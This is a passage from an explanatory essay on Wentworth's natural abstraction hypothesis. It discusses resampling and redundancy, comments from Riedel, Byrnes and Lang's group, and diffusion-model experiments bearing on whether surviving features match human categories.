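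The opposite happens with the energy of a magnet well above its critical temperature, if we know the temperature. An isolated magnet would keep its total energy forever, but after a few sweeps of redrawing, the total energy has almost no correlation with its starting value. This is because each redraw treats a site as though it were exchanging energy with surroundings at that temperature. Physicists use the same rule as a rough model of a magnet in contact with a heat bath, so redrawing has a physical meaning there, but not in every system with the same base distribution.

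The physicist Jess Riedel discussed this difference in a comment on the review by Lang and colleagues. Several of Wentworth's examples, such as temperature and pressure, are what physicists call *hydrodynamic variables*. Riedel agreed with Wentworth that these variables matter because of quantities that are locally conserved in time, not only under resampling. A locally conserved quantity can change in a region only by flowing across the region's boundary, so large-scale differences take a long time to even out. In iron, a hot spot a centimetre across fades within seconds, but one a metre across lasts about half a day.

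Riedel added that the most important practical feature of these variables is that we can use them to predict their own future. If we know how temperature varies across a metal bar, the heat equation gives the temperatures an hour later, without any information about individual atoms. We can't do this with most other variables, because their future depends on many details they leave out. The details that the hydrodynamic variables leave out are usually as random as the conserved quantities allow, so we don't need to track them.

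Survival under resampling does not guarantee this. A base distribution over a system's state at one moment does not include the laws of motion, so two systems with the same distribution have the same F even if they evolve quite differently.

We could include the laws by treating each moment in the system's history as a separate part, as Wentworth does in his example of a box of gas, where successive snapshots serve as the blankets. But if the laws are deterministic and the snapshots are exact, each snapshot determines the next, so redrawing one given the others restores it exactly, and F is the complete history. To get a smaller F, we have to make the snapshots imprecise or add noise, and the result may depend on how we do it. Wentworth listed deterministic computation among the loopholes remaining in his 2022 argument.

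Riedel's own field offers some support for the emphasis on redundancy. He tries to identify the branches of a quantum wavefunction by looking for variables that leave records in many separate places. This follows the physicist Wojciech Zurek, who argues that such records make facts objective, because people who examine different fragments of the surroundings all reach the same answer. The requirement is close to strong redundancy, since each record is enough by itself to determine the variable. But in Zurek's theory, physical interactions create the records over time, whereas resampling starts with a distribution that already contains the redundancy.

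### Judging concepts by prediction

Steve Byrnes, another AI alignment researcher, asked Wentworth why he needed resampling. Wentworth starts with one large model and looks for the abstractions in it. Byrnes proposed starting with a series of situations, each with its own small model, and looking for regularities that connect them. For example, the situations all obey the same laws of physics, and the chairs in one resemble the chairs in the next. A good concept is then part of models that keep making accurate predictions in new situations.

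For the gear, we would learn a model that combines rigid rotation with small vibrations. When we later saw something that seemed to fit the model, we would guess that it applied and use it to infer what we couldn't see. We would judge the concept by how accurate those guesses were.

Byrnes thought redundancy would still have a role in this account, because if a fairly simple model makes many correct predictions, the things it predicts must have contained redundant information. He also saw limits to the idea that good models consist of objects with locations that interact with their neighbours. It is useful to know that it is night-time or that something is illegal, but neither fact has a location in the way a gear does.

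Wentworth replied that Byrnes was describing the inverse of the problem Wentworth was working on. Wentworth wants to calculate the abstractions from a given model. An agent in the world has to infer which models are compatible with the abstractions it has measured. Wentworth planned to study the inverse problem later and expected it to be easier once he had solved the first one cleanly.

Even given this reply, Byrnes's test has the advantage of checking a concept against events, so a bad base distribution eventually leads to bad predictions, whereas resampling from a bad distribution finds abstractions that fit that distribution rather than the real world. The test also explains what makes "gear" a useful concept across many machines, while resampling one gear finds only that gear's speed.

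The test still depends on the observer, who has to choose which situations to include, which predictions matter, and how to measure the complexity of a model. Someone who repairs clocks and someone who melts down scrap metal would make different choices, and might reasonably end up with different concepts.

### Do the surviving features match human categories?

Even if everyone agreed on F, it wouldn't be divided into concepts. Lang and colleagues point out that the mathematics defines all the redundant information at once, so it doesn't separate a gear's speed from its temperature.

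The theory also doesn't require that anyone can read the information. Cryptographers use functions that are easy to compute but extremely hard to reverse. If one mind stores a number and another stores only the scrambled version that such a function produces, they have the same information. The first can easily work out what the second has stored, but the second can't in practice recover the number. Lang and colleagues argue that a claim about shared concepts has to cover how minds represent information, as well as which information they have. Wentworth agreed completely and said this had become the main thing he was working on.

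In the AXRP interview, Wentworth says the theory can't handle mathematical concepts such as a group, although he considers these clearly natural. He hopes someone will eventually extend the theory using category theory, a very general branch of mathematics.

Filan suggested whales as a test of ordinary human categories. Some biblical texts seem to count whales as fish, and biologists now classify them as mammals. If "fish" was a natural abstraction, one of these groups might seem to be wrong. Wentworth replied that natural categories are clusters of similar things, which can overlap and have unclear edges. A whale's shape puts it on the edge of the fish cluster, and its metabolism and genes also place it with the mammals. Once biologists could read genetic code, grouping whales with mammals became more useful for most of their purposes.

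This is a sensible account of whales, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because almost any disputed case could be on the edge of some cluster. Wentworth does say that in a real failure, people would use the same word and constantly confuse one another, because no two of them had quite the same concept. He also allows that some human concepts may fail in this way without refuting the hypothesis.

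His main evidence that people share concepts is how quickly children learn words. There are 2^1,000,000 possible pictures made of a million black or white dots. A child learning by brute force which of them show an apple would need about that many labelled pictures. Babies need one or two, so they must already have some idea of what kinds of things words refer to. This is strong evidence that people share expectations, but much weaker evidence about minds in general, as Lang and colleagues note. It also doesn't show that the shared expectations have anything to do with resampling.

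Soares expects less convergence than Wentworth does. He thinks a definition loose enough to include windows will allow a very large number of natural abstractions, and that the ones a mind uses will depend heavily on its structure, training and goals.

#### Looking for direct tests

A direct test would start with a realistic base distribution, such as one learned from photographs. Researchers would resample small patches many times, measure which features lasted longest, and check whether people have names for them. Nobody seems to have published such a test. In March 2023, Lang and colleagues found the lack of major experiments on the natural abstraction hypothesis worrying, because Wentworth regards it as mainly an empirical claim. Wentworth replied that he had run some fairly simple checks the previous summer on neural networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. Those checks concerned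 information at a distance rather than redundancy.

A commenter on *Abstractions as Redundant Information* proposed something closer to a resampling test. One neural network would summarise an image with a small patch missing, and a second would use the summary to predict the patch. Running the second network in reverse would show which features of a patch relate to the rest of the image. The commenter hadn't built this, but noted that researchers were already training image models on similar tasks.

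The physicists Antonio Sclocchi, Alessandro Favero and Matthieu Wyart (2025) ran the most relevant published experiments, though they didn't design them to test Wentworth's argument. They added random noise to photographs, then used a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, to turn each noisy picture into a clean one. The result is a new picture that is plausible, by the model's estimate, given what the noise left visible.

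Adding noise to a picture and then removing it is very close to one round of resampling with two parts, the clean picture and its noisy copy. Adding noise draws a new copy given the picture, and removing it draws a new picture given the copy. The base distribution is the distribution of photographs that the model has learned.

With a little added noise, the new picture usually showed the same kind of thing as the original but differed in its details. With more noise, the fine details changed gradually, but the chance of keeping the same category dropped sharply at a certain noise level. Beyond that level, the new picture could show a different kind of thing and still contain small elements of the original. The same pattern appeared in a mathematical model that builds data through a tree of choices, from the general category down to the details.

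At low noise, the category survives while the details change, as we would expect if human categories were long-lasting information. At high noise, fragments of the original image outlast its category, which doesn't fit that view well. This doesn't refute the view, because the noise affects every pixel at once, whereas Wentworth redraws one part and leaves the others intact, so they can restore the information they share with it. The experiments also used categories people had chosen in advance, so they could show how well those categories survive, but not whether resampling would have found them.
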